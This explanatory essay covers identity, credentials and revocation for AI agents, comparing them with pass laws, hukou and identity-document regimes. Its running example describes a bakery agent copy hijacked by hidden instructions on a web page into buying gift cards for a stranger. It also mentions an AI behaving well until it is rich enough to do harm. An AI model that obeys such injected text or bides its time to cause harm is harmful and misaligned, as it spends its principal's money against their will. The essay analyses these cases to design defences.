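Suppose a bakery chain has an agent that buys supplies, with permission to spend up to £500. The operator makes a thousand copies of it, including its keys and permissions. Copy 12 starts two sub-agents, one to compare flour prices and one to place orders. Copy 700 opens a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions to buy gift cards instead of flour and send the codes to a stranger, and it follows them.

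| Credential | The thousand copies | Copy 12's sub-agents | Copy 700 after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Valid for all | Valid if they run the same model | Valid |
| Configuration | Valid for all | Does not describe them, since their instructions differ | Valid, unless the attacker also changed the stored instructions |
| Running process | Valid, but tells copies apart only if each has its own certificate | Each needs its own, unless both run inside copy 12's process | Valid |
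| Delegated authority | Valid for all, if the token can be copied | Valid only if copy 12 shares its token or issues new ones | Valid until someone revokes it |

The model credential should stay valid throughout, because what it certifies is still true. Copy 700 now works for a thief, but its other three credentials are also still true. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection: the hostile text arrives in material the agent reads, so its stored instructions and their hash do not change. The process is still the one SPIRE approved, and the bakery did give the permission. A supplier who checked all four credentials would find nothing wrong.

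The permission is the credential that most needs to change. A thousand copies with £500 each can spend £500,000, which the bakery never intended. The bakery could divide the £500 among the copies, or have its payment provider count all their spending against a single limit. The sub-agent comparing prices needs no money, and the other should get only part of copy 12's allowance. Copy 700 should lose its permission at once, but until someone notices that something has happened, only the limits contain the damage. Restricting the agent to approved food suppliers would stop the gift card purchases but not an overpriced order of flour.

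Copying also makes votes and ratings easier to rig. If each copy of the bakery's agent could rate a supplier, the bakery could leave a thousand reviews. Someone rigging a vote or a rating usually has to recruit or invent accomplices, but an agent's operator only needs more computing power.

### Hardware that vouches for software

Attestation is a signed report on what software a machine is running. SPIRE's checks are a form of it, but they do little against a dishonest operator who controls the whole machine. Hardware attestation is meant for that case and uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a report that identifies the program inside. If it also creates the agent's secret key and never releases it, someone who copies the agent's files does not get the key.

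This is the closest an agent comes to having a body, but it does not make the agent unique. An operator can start the same program on a thousand chips and get a thousand valid reports. The sealed area will also run a hijacked agent as normal, because the attacker has changed what the agent reads, not its code. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a program takes up to 1.3 times as long to run this way. The method also needs special hardware, and users have to trust the manufacturer even though researchers have extracted secret keys from some of these chips.

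### A separate key for each agent

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent an identifier on a public blockchain and two pairs of keys. The person or company in charge of the agent uses one pair to manage the identifier, and the agent signs with the other. Issuers then test the agent and sign credentials about its origin, abilities and compliance with regulations.

When two agents meet, the checking agent sends the other a new random number to sign along with its credentials. Because the number is new each time, an eavesdropper can't reuse an old reply. The checking agent then sets a small task, such as summarising a passage and computing its hash, to see whether the other agent and its tools are working. Finally, each agent computes a hash of their conversation, and they compare the results to make sure they have the same record of it.

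Registering an agent cost about $0.88 at average prices and took 15.37 seconds. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or 50 pairs did at once. Giving each of the bakery's thousand copies its own identity would cost about $880, which a large firm could afford. The delay matters more for short-lived agents. Just registering one of the 20-millisecond agents that Hadfield and colleagues have in mind would take more than 700 times as long as the agent lasts.

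Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot impersonate an agent without its secret key, provided that the standard cryptography holds and that the issuers and whoever set up the agent acted honestly. The proof does not cover an operator who puts the same key in a thousand copies of an agent, all of which would pass the identity check. If one of those copies had picked up hostile text elsewhere, it would probably still pass the whole procedure, because it has the key and can still summarise a passage, and comparing conversations would not expose the text.

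### A verifiable record of what the agent did

Grigor and colleagues worry about the host, the party whose computers run the agent. A host could swap the model for another, alter the agent's answers or write them itself, and some developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. The proposed remedy starts with an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify the output of each. The agent's identifier is the hash of that document:

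ID = Hash(model, tools, methods of verification)

Each output then comes with a record of the steps that led to it and proofs that those steps took place. Grigor and colleagues recommend "Web Proofs" for agents that get their answers from a model on another company's servers, as most do. The host and an independent notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the model company, so neither can complete it alone, but only the host can read what passes through. The notary signs a sealed record of the exchange, and the host can later reveal parts of it to a verifier while keeping passwords and private instructions hidden.

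In tests with five commercial models, the first message took 16–77% longer with a proof than without one. By the 32nd message, the delay was about two to eight times the normal time, because each request resends the whole conversation. Routing requests through a trusted chip was much faster, adding at most about 20%, but the chip then has access to everything in plain text. A mathematical proof of the model's own computation would need neither a notary nor a special chip, but it is far too slow. One such proof took about 15 seconds per output for a network with only 61,000 parameters, and today's large models have many billions.

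Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that proves where each of its decisions came from. A decision took 5.8 seconds with Web Proofs and 4.2 seconds with the trusted chip, which is fast enough for an agent that trades occasionally.

A dishonest notary could break the scheme. A host could also present an old proof as new, or run the agent several times and show only the result it likes. The method does not yet cover agents that work in parallel, so it could not handle copy 12 and its sub-agents together. For copy 700, it would accurately record a hijacked agent buying gift cards. An investigator could use that record to find which page the hostile text came from, though it wouldn't prevent the purchase.

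### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats the problem as one for courts and begins with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up their slow internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

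Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identity to deal with such a case. Thin identity ties each action to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity distinguishes the agents from one another as lasting units, each with reasonably coherent goals, so that a particular agent can be fined or lose its licence.

The case for thick identity starts from the limits of holding only humans liable. The principal may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Even a careful principal can't foresee every decision an agent makes, and watching each one would defeat the purpose of having an agent. When a shop worker commits a murder, the law punishes the worker and not only the employer, because the worker was best placed to prevent it. Arbel and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to agents. An agent pursues goals and changes course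 when one route becomes harder, so a penalty that hinders those goals should change its behavior.

But the penalty has to fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them succeeds, a court has to punish both. By this test, the bakery's ordinary copies might count as one agent, since they share a goal. Copy 700 would be a different agent after the attack, although its model, process and credentials are unchanged. None of the four credentials tracks goals, so none provides thick identity.

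### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, instead of trying to work out how many agents there are. Humans would own the A-corp and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would list its owners and public keys.

At the start, an AI manager would receive the company's master key, which it could use to issue tokens with narrower powers. One token might let a sub-agent read prices, and another might let a different sub-agent spend up to $100. A supplier would check the signature on an order against the registry. If the token covered the order, the order would bind the company, even if the sub-agent had exceeded its role. If the bakery's agents belonged to an A-corp and copy 700's token allowed the purchase, the A-corp would have to pay for the gift cards. No court would need to decide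 whether copy 700 was still the same agent.

The registry provides thin identity by naming the A-corp's owners. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could hold them personally liable for fraud or for giving the company too little money. Thick identity is supposed to develop inside the company. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gave wide powers to an agent with different goals could lose everything, so it would have reason to delegate carefully. A-corps whose agents worked against each other would run out of money, and those that survived would each tend to act as if they had a single set of goals.

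Arbel and colleagues, like Hadfield, doubt that a voluntary scheme can protect strangers whom an agent harms. They add that some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with. They therefore argue that the law should eventually require agents that act in public to do so through an A-corp, and require businesses to check their credentials. Such a law would make the A-corp credential an internal passport for agents.

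One objection is that fines work on people because people have desires and fears, which an AI may lack. Arbel and colleagues reply that the proposal depends only on how AIs behave, and they have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation is some evidence, but the models in it have nothing to lose from a fine. The threat of a fine would also be weak if the human owners could empty the company's account at will. Arbel and colleagues accept that owners might do this, but suggest that owners of a successful A-corp would let its AIs spend some of the money on their own goals.

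Critics also fear that an AI with property could behave well until it was rich enough to do serious harm. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could see and seize an A-corp's assets, and that a lawful way to acquire resources makes breaking the law less attractive. But seizure usually comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic. Critics also worry that AIs would come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful to criminals. Arbel and colleagues think naming the owners would make A-corps a poor tool for crime.

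Argentina's bill for companies run by AI, which the government sent to Congress in May 2026, has made this dispute less hypothetical. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues respond that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that it is better if they do so under registered names with assets a court can reach. The bill would make the company pay for harm its agents cause and put "Automatizada" in its name. But Arbel and colleagues criticise it for having no registry of keys and not requiring owners to identify themselves, which means a victim might never discover which company to sue.

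The argument for thin identity is stronger because it relies on company registers and digital signatures, which already work. The argument for thick identity is a prediction about how markets would shape companies that do not yet exist. Even if the prediction is right, the lasting entity is the company, since every AI inside it could be replaced.

### Whether the principal or the agent holds the passport

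The Agent Identity Document, which Grigor and colleagues compare to a passport, works more like the certificate for a model of car. A thousand identical agents share one identifier, and changing the AI model or tools listed in the document produces a new identifier. A process certificate can tell the copies apart, but it expires quickly and the process may not last much longer. A passport identifies one holder, who remains the same person for years and cannot be duplicated.

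The principal fits that description much better. A person has a body and a company has an entry in an official register, and both normally outlast the agent. A registry can check a face or a company record before tying an agent to its principal, as a passport office would.

The resemblance is weaker when the agent uses the credential. A border guard can compare the traveller with the photograph, but a shop sees only a signature. Anyone who copies the key can act in the principal's name, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can do so without copying the key. A shop can therefore use the binding between agent and principal to identify who is answerable for an order, but not to check whether that person wanted it.

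## Checks on demand

In 1952, a South African law with "Abolition of Passes" in its title introduced the reference book, or *dompas*. Until then, Africans had needed as many as 27 different documents for work, travel and residence, according to an estimate in a report by the International Commission of Jurists (1960), a lawyers' human rights organisation. The book replaced most of them, but the act also made women and thousands of other previously exempt people carry papers. A 1955 government report, quoted in the Dictionary of South African English's entry for *reference book*, compared the new document to a passport.

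### The reference book

The passbook contained its holder's photograph, residence permits, employers' signatures and tax certificates, according to *Vorster agrees to abolish passbooks*, a newspaper report from John Vorster's time as prime minister. An officer could use it to check who people were and whether they were allowed to be in town. Africans needed a permit to stay in an urban area for more than 72 hours unless they had lived there since birth, had worked there for one employer for ten years, or had lived there lawfully for 15. The wives and dependent children of some men who qualified could also stay without one if they lived with them.

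The act, quoted in The Press' *Where's Your Pass?* (1970), let any authorised officer ask for the book "at any time". The police stopped people in the street, waited at stations for commuters from the townships, and hammered on doors at night. The law also required white South Africans to show their identity cards, but the police rarely asked.

Failing to produce the book was itself a crime, so someone with every right to live in Johannesburg could go to jail for leaving it at home. A faulty book could also lead to jail. In Natal, the police arrested an illiterate man for allegedly removing pages 33 to 48 from his. He could not pay the £10 fine, so he went to jail, and afterwards he could not find work because he had a criminal record. A friend who could read then noticed that the printer had left those pages out and put in pages 49 to 64 twice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction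 on appeal.

Many prisoners were in jail because they were poor. In *Justice in South Africa* (1973), the lawyer Albie Sachs cites an official inquiry from the 1940s which found that 82% of African prisoners at eleven urban centres were there because they had not paid a fine. The prisons hired out convicts with short sentences to farmers for a small daily charge, more than 40,000 of them in 1952. Sachs's figures cover all offences, but many of those sentenced were pass offenders, so a man who left the countryside to escape farm work could end up doing it as a prisoner.

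Employers had to help enforce the system. From 1957, Africans in specified areas could not get a job without a reference book, and officials could refuse to let a man work in town if his last employer had not released him. From 1964, workers had to register with state labour bureaux, which controlled who could be hired. By the early 1980s, an employer who took on an "illegal" worker risked a fine of up to R500 for a first offence, and the government was proposing to raise it to R5,000. Officials were by then moving their checks from the streets to homes and workplaces, where employers afraid of a fine would do some of the checking.

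### Seventeen million prosecutions

In *Pass Laws and the Disorganization and Reorganization of the African Population* (1984), the sociologist Michael Savage used police reports and other official records to count 17,252,146 arrests and prosecutions under the pass laws from 1916 to 1981/2. The highest annual figure was 693,661, in 1967/8.

| Period | Average per year | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
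| 1916–1920 | 32,400 | 89 |
| 1936–1940 | 150,500 | 412 |
| 1951–1955 | 324,900 | 890 |
| 1965/6–1969/70 | 621,600 | 1,703 |
| 1975/6–1979/80 | 299,100 | 819 |
| 1980/1–1981/2 | 193,500 | 530 |

These are counts of cases, so the same person could appear many times. They include curfew and labour offences, so not every case began with a missing book, but they leave out people whom officials expelled from a town without prosecuting. Savage treats the figures as rough orders of magnitude, partly because a reporter obtained the minutes of a 1974 meeting at which senior officials agreed to "colour" some of the statistics.

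Savage shows that the fall in prosecutions after 1968 was mostly not a relaxation. From the early 1970s the police took many of the people they arrested to "aid centres", where officials reviewed each case and could release someone whose valid book was at home. In 1975 the centres received 221,537 people and spared 55% of them prosecution. They also sent 61,242 people to the "homelands", the rural territories that the government assigned to Africans. Savage estimates that the centres prevented about 96,300 prosecutions a year, which explains only part of the fall. The government also kept people out of the cities by building too few houses. In August and September 1981 it deported 3,666 people from Cape Town without a court hearing, treating them as foreigners because it had declared their homeland independent.

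Even so, people kept coming. In 1981 a minister said that 85,436 of the 199,600 Africans in greater Cape Town were there illegally, and most observers thought the true number was higher. A 1979 calculation, which Savage reprints, helps explain why people took the risk. A worker from the Lebowa homeland who spent nine months of the year working illegally in Johannesburg and the other three in jail could raise his income by 255%. Even with three months of work and nine in jail, he would gain 85%.

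In January 1986, President P. W. Botha called the pass law system "too costly" and obsolete, and in April he ended arrests under the laws, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Botha ends hated ‘pass laws’*. Africans had protested against the laws for decades, and in 1960 the police had shot dead 69 protesters at Sharpeville. The government had also admitted that the controls were not stopping migration to the cities, and it now hoped that urban life would lower the birth rate. The South African Government's *Abolition of Influx Control Act 68 of 1986* (1986) repealed the laws.

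Officials still had other ways to control where people lived. *New pass laws*, an article from that year, reports that the police arrested 1,500 Africans for trespass in the first month after Botha's announcement. People would not have to carry the replacement identity document, but an officer could still demand proof of identity "without delay". Failing to give it carried a R500 fine or six months in jail, a higher penalty than the old one for not producing a pass. Africans needed an approved house or plot to live in a city, and there was a severe shortage of both.

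### Hukou and the death of Sun Zhigang

Chinese police could also detain people for not having the right papers. Custody and repatriation centres, which became a national system in 1982, were officially meant to help beggars and homeless people and return them to where their hukou (household registration) was. In 1991 the government extended the system to migrants who lacked any of three documents: an identity card, a temporary residence permit or an employment permit. The legal scholar Xu Zhiyong describes the change in China Change's *A Beautiful China 4 Working to Abolish the Custody and Repatriation System* (2024).

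The centres gave cities a financial reason to check papers. Froissart writes in *The Sun Zhigang Case* that when the central government told cities in 2001 to stop taxing migrants, the cities made up for the lost revenue with more police checks and detentions. Centre staff extorted money from detainees and made them work to pay for their stay and their journey home.

On 17 March 2003, police in Guangzhou stopped Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old graphic designer who had arrived less than a month earlier to take a job. He was carrying neither his identity card nor a residence permit. His roommate brought the card to the police station that evening and offered to pay bail, but the police would not release him. His employer also produced the missing document within hours, according to China Daily's *Tragedy spurs end to 21-year-old rule on vagrants* (2003). The police sent him to a custody centre anyway,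 where he died on 20 March. The centre said the cause was heart failure. An autopsy that his father demanded found injuries from a beating, and investigators later established that guards had ordered other detainees to attack him.

A Guangzhou newspaper, the *Southern Metropolis News*, reported that the detention had been illegal from the start, because the province's rules did not allow someone with an identity card, a home and a job to be detained just for lacking a residence permit. Xu and two other scholars asked the national legislature to review whether the custody rules were constitutional. The government repealed them in June, before the legislature had ruled, and replaced the centres with shelters that adults could generally leave when they wished. Froissart thinks the government deliberately acted before the legislature could rule, since a ruling on personal freedom would have given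 people a way to challenge the hukou system.

Under that system, nearly 358 million people live away from their registered residence, according to Bonet (2026), in *'Hukou,' the invisible border that follows China's internal migrants*. They are now more likely to encounter it at a school or a hospital than in the street. In June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to gradually separate basic public services from hukou. According to official figures reported at the time by the state-run news site China.com.cn, more than 250 million long-term city residents had no local registration, and those with a residence permit could use about three-quarters of basic public services. Cities may still ration the rest using points awarded for years of work and residence.

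### One signed request

Web Bot Auth is a method for signing the requests that a bot or agent sends to a website. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. Suppose the bakery chain's purchasing agent wants to read a flour supplier's price list. The agent runs on a platform that publishes its public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed address on its own website. When the agent requests the page, the platform's software adds the following information:

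| Field | Value in this request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The platform's web address | Shows where the key directory is |
| Signed destination | The name of the supplier's website | Prevents use of the signature at other sites |
| Created | 10:00 | Start of the period of validity |
| Expires | 10:05 | End of that period |
| Key identifier | A hash of the public key | Picks out the right key in the directory |
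| Tag | web-bot-auth | Shows what the signature is for |
| Signature | A short string, s | Lets the supplier detect a forgery |

To produce s, the platform signs the first six fields together as one record, m:

m = (platform address, destination, created, expires, key identifier, tag)

The supplier's server, or a service such as Cloudflare, first checks the tag and the times. It then fetches the platform's key directory, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the key that matches the identifier. Next it reconstructs m from the request and uses the public key to check s. If the check succeeds, the supplier decides under its own rules whether to admit the platform's agents, limit how many pages they can request or turn them away.

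The supplier has to look up the key by web address and identifier together. If it used the identifier alone, an attacker whose key the supplier already knew could sign a request with that key, put the platform's address on it and pass as the platform. The platform could not detect this, because the supplier would never open the platform's directory.

If a thief copies all these fields from a log at 10:01, the thief can attach them to any request to the same supplier until 10:05, even one that submits an order form instead of reading a page. The signature covers the destination website but not the page, the type of request or its contents. The supplier might still ask for a login before accepting an order. The thief cannot use the signature on another website, change the expiry time or sign anything new.

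Five minutes is a short time for a signature to be valid. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours, which would give a thief most of a day to use a copy. The platform can make a copy less useful by also signing the page address, the type of request and a hash of the contents. The supplier can ask for a number that works only once and refuse any repeat. The draft requires none of these precautions, partly because most bots only read pages, and hashing the contents of every request would add work. It would be much worse if someone stole the secret key, because they could sign new requests until the supplier stopped accepting it.

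A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the platform's directory signed those fields. As Meunier and Major stress, it does not prove who runs the platform, whether the agent is harmless or whether the agent is allowed to do what it asks to do. It also doesn't identify the bakery, because the draft advises against tying keys to individual people, and a platform can sign for all its customers with one key. Copy 700, the bakery agent that a malicious web page hijacked, would pass this check.

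A missing signature proves even less. Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, and a website that receives an unsigned request has "learned nothing about the sender". Signing is voluntary, and the draft gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned visitors worse, though they can still do so. People already dispute whether the method will close parts of the web to those who don't sign.

Web Bot Auth is still a draft, although the general method of signing web requests is a finished standard. It has got further than the "agent passport" drafts, because a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted it. The Meunier and Major draft of 1 September 2026 was the first version under the group's name, and it expires in March 2027 unless the group updates it. The group's charter set a target of April 2026 for sending a specification to the organisation's steering group, but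 the draft had not reached that stage in September. Companies started signing requests before the standard was finished. Cloudflare reported in 2025 that OpenAI was already doing so for its Operator agent.

### A token for an account

The working group's charter excludes two things many agents need: a way to identify the user behind the agent, and access to services built for software instead of people. Agents usually get these through OAuth, a 2012 standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released by the AI company Anthropic in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to tools. It uses OAuth when a tool on another company's servers requires permission.

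Suppose the bakery's agent needs to read invoices in an online accounting service. It contacts the service's MCP server, which refuses the request and points it to a login page. The bakery's manager logs in there, sees that the agent is asking to read invoices, and approves. The service then issues a one-time code, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token. The software must also present a secret it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot get a token.

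The agent attaches the token to every request. Each time, the server checks that the token comes from an issuer it trusts, hasn't expired, is meant for this server, and covers the action. If the agent tries to delete an invoice, the server should refuse, because the manager only allowed the agent to read invoices. Under the November 2025 version of MCP, a server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass on a token it receives. Otherwise, a malicious tool could collect tokens and use them elsewhere.

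A valid token proves that the account holder or an administrator granted this access and that it still applies, but not that the program presenting it is the one the manager approved. An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it can read the invoices until it expires. Extensions to OAuth can tie a token to a secret key, which makes a copy useless without that key, but that version of MCP does not require them. It also makes authorisation optional, so some servers may accept requests without a token.

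OAuth is an established standard, while MCP is an open specification that changes more often and has dated versions. In December 2025, Anthropic handed MCP over to a foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation.

### A signed order to pay

A token that allows an agent to spend money is risky if it doesn't specify what the money is for. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025 with backing from more than 60 companies, uses signed "mandates" to record what the buyer agreed to. It began as one company's open specification rather than a standard from an independent body.

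If the bakery's manager is present, the supplier's software signs a list of the goods and their price. The manager then reads the list and signs it with a key on their phone or computer. A separate payment mandate lets the bank and the card network know that an agent is involved. If there is a dispute, the supplier can show which goods and price the manager approved.

If the manager is away, the agent relies on instructions the manager signed earlier, which might allow it to spend up to £500 on flour before Friday. The supplier can compare the order with the instructions and refuse it if they don't match, so one of the agent's thousand copies could not use them to buy gift cards from an honest shop. The signature proves that someone used the manager's key to approve those limits, but not that the manager would have wanted this order. It also doesn't stop the copies from each presenting the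 same instructions to a different supplier, so the payment provider would still have to keep a running total.

### How the checks compare

A South African without a valid pass book could go for weeks without meeting a policeman who asked to see it. Near the peak, in 1970, prosecutions that year equalled about 4% of the African population. People could weigh the risk of arrest against the wages they would earn, and many thousands settled in cities where they were not legally allowed to be. A server can easily check every request, so an agent without a credential will fail every time at a site that requires one. Some sites will check only at the start of a visit and then let the agent use a temporary pass. Even so, a credential rule on the web leaves much less room for evasion than the pass laws did. It also applies in far fewer places, because each site decides whether to have one, while the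 pass laws applied even in the street and in people's own homes.

The text of South Africa's pass laws was a poor guide to how often the police would enforce them. In May 1942 the wartime government suspended enforcement in the major cities without repealing the laws. *At War with the Pass Laws?* (Shear, 2013) examines this episode. In 1980 the government lifted the 72-hour limit in Pretoria as an experiment, and prosecutions there fell from 44,874 to 14,325 in a year. Officials in Bloemfontein were supposed to try the same thing but seem to have ignored the instruction. Individual officers also had discretion. An official at an aid centre could release someone whose book was at home, while the police in Guangzhou kept Sun in custody even after his roommate had brought his identity card.

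A website's rule gives the same result for every agent that sends the same request, and the site's owner can look up why it refused one. This protects agents from a hostile or greedy official, but it leaves nobody to excuse an honest mistake. If a platform's key directory goes offline, websites without a saved copy of its keys can't verify any of its agents. Meunier and Major point out that such a failure doesn't show whether the agents are honest, but a site with a strict rule will turn them all away at once. Website owners would need to write exceptions for such cases in advance, or give the agent's principal a way to reach a person.

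The comparison is weakest on punishment. A server that rejects an agent's signature returns an error message, and the agent can try again or go elsewhere. Nobody goes to jail, loses a job because of a criminal record or dies in custody. A refusal is much closer to a city today denying a service to a family with the wrong hukou registration. The harm depends on the service and on whether there is another way to get it. The bakery can order its flour by phone, but someone whose agent cannot get through to the only clinic in town may have no alternative.

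## Tracing and withdrawing documents after issue

Juliana Deguis Pierre was born in 1984 in a *batey*, a settlement for sugar workers, in the Dominican Republic. Her father, a labourer from Haiti, declared her birth at the local registry, and she had a Dominican birth certificate. When she handed it in to get an identity card, the Central Electoral Board, which runs the civil registry, refused, saying her registration had been irregular because her parents were Haitian. Deguis sued, as Santana Nina (2022) recounts in *Investigación sobre Implementación de la Ley 169-14*. On 23 September 2013 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against her, and its reasoning covered everyone born in the country since 1929 to parents in a similar position.

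### Dominicans who lost their papers

From 1929 to 2010 the constitution gave citizenship to almost anyone born in the country, but not to the children of foreigners "in transit". For most of that time the law did not clearly define the phrase. Some registrars entered the children of undocumented migrants as Dominicans, and others turned the parents away. The tribunal decided that such migrants had always counted as in transit, even if they had settled. It also noted that neither of Deguis's parents had an identity card when her father declared her birth. A registrar had accepted the declaration, but the entry was still on file, so officials could re-examine it under a stricter rule.

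According to a 2015 Human Rights Watch investigation, people without valid papers could not register their children, enrol in school, take a formal job or travel inside the country without risking expulsion. Civil society groups estimated that the ruling affected hundreds of thousands of people, and Riamny Méndez, writing seven years later, put the number at more than 200,000. The official count of about 61,000 covers only people who were already in the registry. The higher estimates also include people who were never registered, and nobody has a list of them.

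After an international outcry, Congress passed Law 169-14 in May 2014, which put people who were already in the registry in Group A and those who were not in Group B. The Board could have helped Group A simply by accepting its own entries as valid, but it copied them into separate registers and tried to annul the originals. Human Rights Watch found that many people still could not use their new papers to register a child or enrol at a university, and that soldiers and immigration officers had expelled some people with valid documents. By September 2021, about 26,000 of the 61,000 had received their documents.

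People in Group B had to register as foreigners in the country of their birth and could apply for naturalisation two years later. Registration was open for only 180 days. Santana Nina reports that 8,768 people applied and that the interior ministry approved 7,159. By April 2021 two presidents had signed decrees naturalising 799 of them, but in October 2022 the ministry had still not sworn them in, so they had no Dominican papers. People who missed the deadline had no other route. One of them was Rosanna, a 17-year-old whose case reached a legal aid group in the final month. She had already had to leave school and was selling fruit for less than $3 a bucket.

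Progress since then has been slow. *Update on statelessness, including the Global Alliance* (2026), from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), reports that 448 naturalised people received birth certificates and identity cards in 2025. A UNHCR factsheet (2026) adds that 158 people in Group B received their original case files that spring. In May 2026, protesters outside the National Palace said the law had helped fewer than half of Group A, which fits the 2021 figure of 43%. They also said officials had suspended documents people had held for years. Dominican Today's *If I’m not Dominican, neither is Abinader* (2026) reported the protest under a headline that called the protesters Haitians.

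The ruling still stands. In January 2026 the foreign minister denied that the government was trying to reverse it, according to DR1's *Foreign Minister denies efforts to reverse landmark citizenship ruling* (2026). Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Dominican Republic 2025* describes continuing bureaucratic obstacles to getting identity documents. *Denationalization in the Dominican Republic*, an academic article, argues that officials conceded just enough to get the case off the front pages while keeping the exclusion in place. The figures for Group B strongly support this view. The law did more for Group A, though tens of thousands of people were still waiting seven years after it passed.

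### The ethnic entry on Rwandan identity cards

A registry can also endanger people whose documents remain valid. In the 1930s Belgian colonial officials in Rwanda issued identity cards that recorded each holder's ethnic group as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. Children took their father's group. After independence in 1962, Rwandan governments kept ethnic group on the cards and used it to apply quotas in schools and public jobs. In April 1994 Hutu extremists began a genocide of the Tutsi minority. Soldiers and militiamen at roadblocks demanded people's cards and killed those whose cards were marked Tutsi. The genocide killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days.

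Tutsi travellers were in danger with or without a card, because the card identified them as Tutsi and not having one made the militiamen suspicious. Only an official could change the ethnic entry, though some Tutsi had bribed one to do it. The cards did not cause the genocide, and the killers often identified victims without them. In the countryside neighbours knew each other's families, and militiamen killed some people who had Hutu cards but looked Tutsi to them. Where nobody knew a traveller, however, the card let the killers identify that person as Tutsi.

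In peace talks in 1993, the government agreed that a transitional government would leave ethnicity off new documents, but the transitional government had not taken office when the killing began. Better security for the registry would not have helped, because anyone shown the card could read the ethnicity on it, and the entry was usually correct. The officials who introduced the entry could not have known how people would use it 60 years later, which is a reason to record as little as possible in any registry, including one for agents.

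### Registration as an off-switch

Hadfield wants governments to be able to stop law-breaking agents by withdrawing their registration. This would require a law obliging anyone who does business with an agent to check its registration first, but the government would not have to find the computer the agent runs on. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a new worker may work in the country, and so do banks that open an account for an unregistered company. If suppliers, banks and customers all had to turn away unregistered agents, cancelling an agent's registration would quickly make it useless for business. Developers would then have a reason to train agents to the required standard.

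Hadfield makes a similar argument about the most advanced AI models. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not yet tested for, the government could suspend registrations and halt the use of those models. Customers' software might check a model's status with each request.

Cancelling an agent's registration stops it only if other people refuse to deal with it. South Africa's government also relied on employers when it fined them for hiring workers without the right papers, yet people kept finding illegal work. An agent that breaks into computers does not need its victims to accept its registration, and its owner can keep running it after the government cancels that registration. Hadfield also leaves open whether a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines should have to check its registration. If a supplier checks an agent's registration only when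 opening an account for it, the agent could keep ordering for months after losing its registration.

### Revocation lists and short-lived tokens

An issuer can tell verifiers about cancellations by publishing a revocation list, a signed list of the credentials it has cancelled. Each verifier downloads the list from time to time. If the flour supplier downloads it every hour, on the hour, and the issuer cancels the bakery agent's credential at 10:05, the supplier will keep accepting that credential for another 55 minutes.

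The supplier could instead ask the issuer about each credential as it arrives. This closes the gap but slows every request, and the supplier has to decide what to do if the issuer doesn't answer. Letting the agent in anyway would also let in a thief who can block the answer, but refusing would shut out every honest agent when the issuer has a fault.

Another method is to issue tokens that expire within minutes and keep replacing them. To withdraw an agent's permission, the issuer simply stops sending new ones. Suppose a thief steals the token that lets the bakery's agent read invoices, just after it was issued, and uses it 10 times a second. If nobody notices, the number of uses is:

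uses = requests per second × seconds until the token expires

| Limit on the token | Calculation | Most times the thief can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Expires after an hour | 10 × 3,600 | 36,000 |
| Expires after five minutes | 10 × 300 | 3,000 |
| Works only 50 times | Fixed limit | 50 |

The limit of 50 comes from an idea in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* argues that expiry times alone work poorly for agents because agents act so quickly, and suggests also limiting how many operations a credential allows. If reading the invoices normally takes 40 requests, a limit of 50 is enough for the agent, while the thief would use it up in five seconds. The accounting service would have to count the requests, and if it runs on several servers, they would all need to share the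 count.

Short expiry times also have drawbacks. If each of the bakery's thousand copies had its own token, the bakery would need 12,000 new tokens an hour instead of 1,000. If the issuer went offline for more than five minutes, all the copies would have to stop work. An agent with a long task also needs a way to renew its token, usually a second secret that lasts longer. Anyone who steals that secret can keep renewing tokens until the issuer cancels it.

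### Why a cancellation may miss sub-agents

Revocation is harder when agents delegate to other agents, and South describes the problem as largely unsolved. Suppose copy 12 of the bakery's agent needs a sub-agent to order flour. It can request a second token with narrower permissions from the server that issued its own. The server then has a record of both tokens and can cancel them together, but copy 12 has to wait for it to respond. Some newer token formats let copy 12 make the narrower token without contacting anyone. This is quicker, but the issuer may never have a record of the second token.

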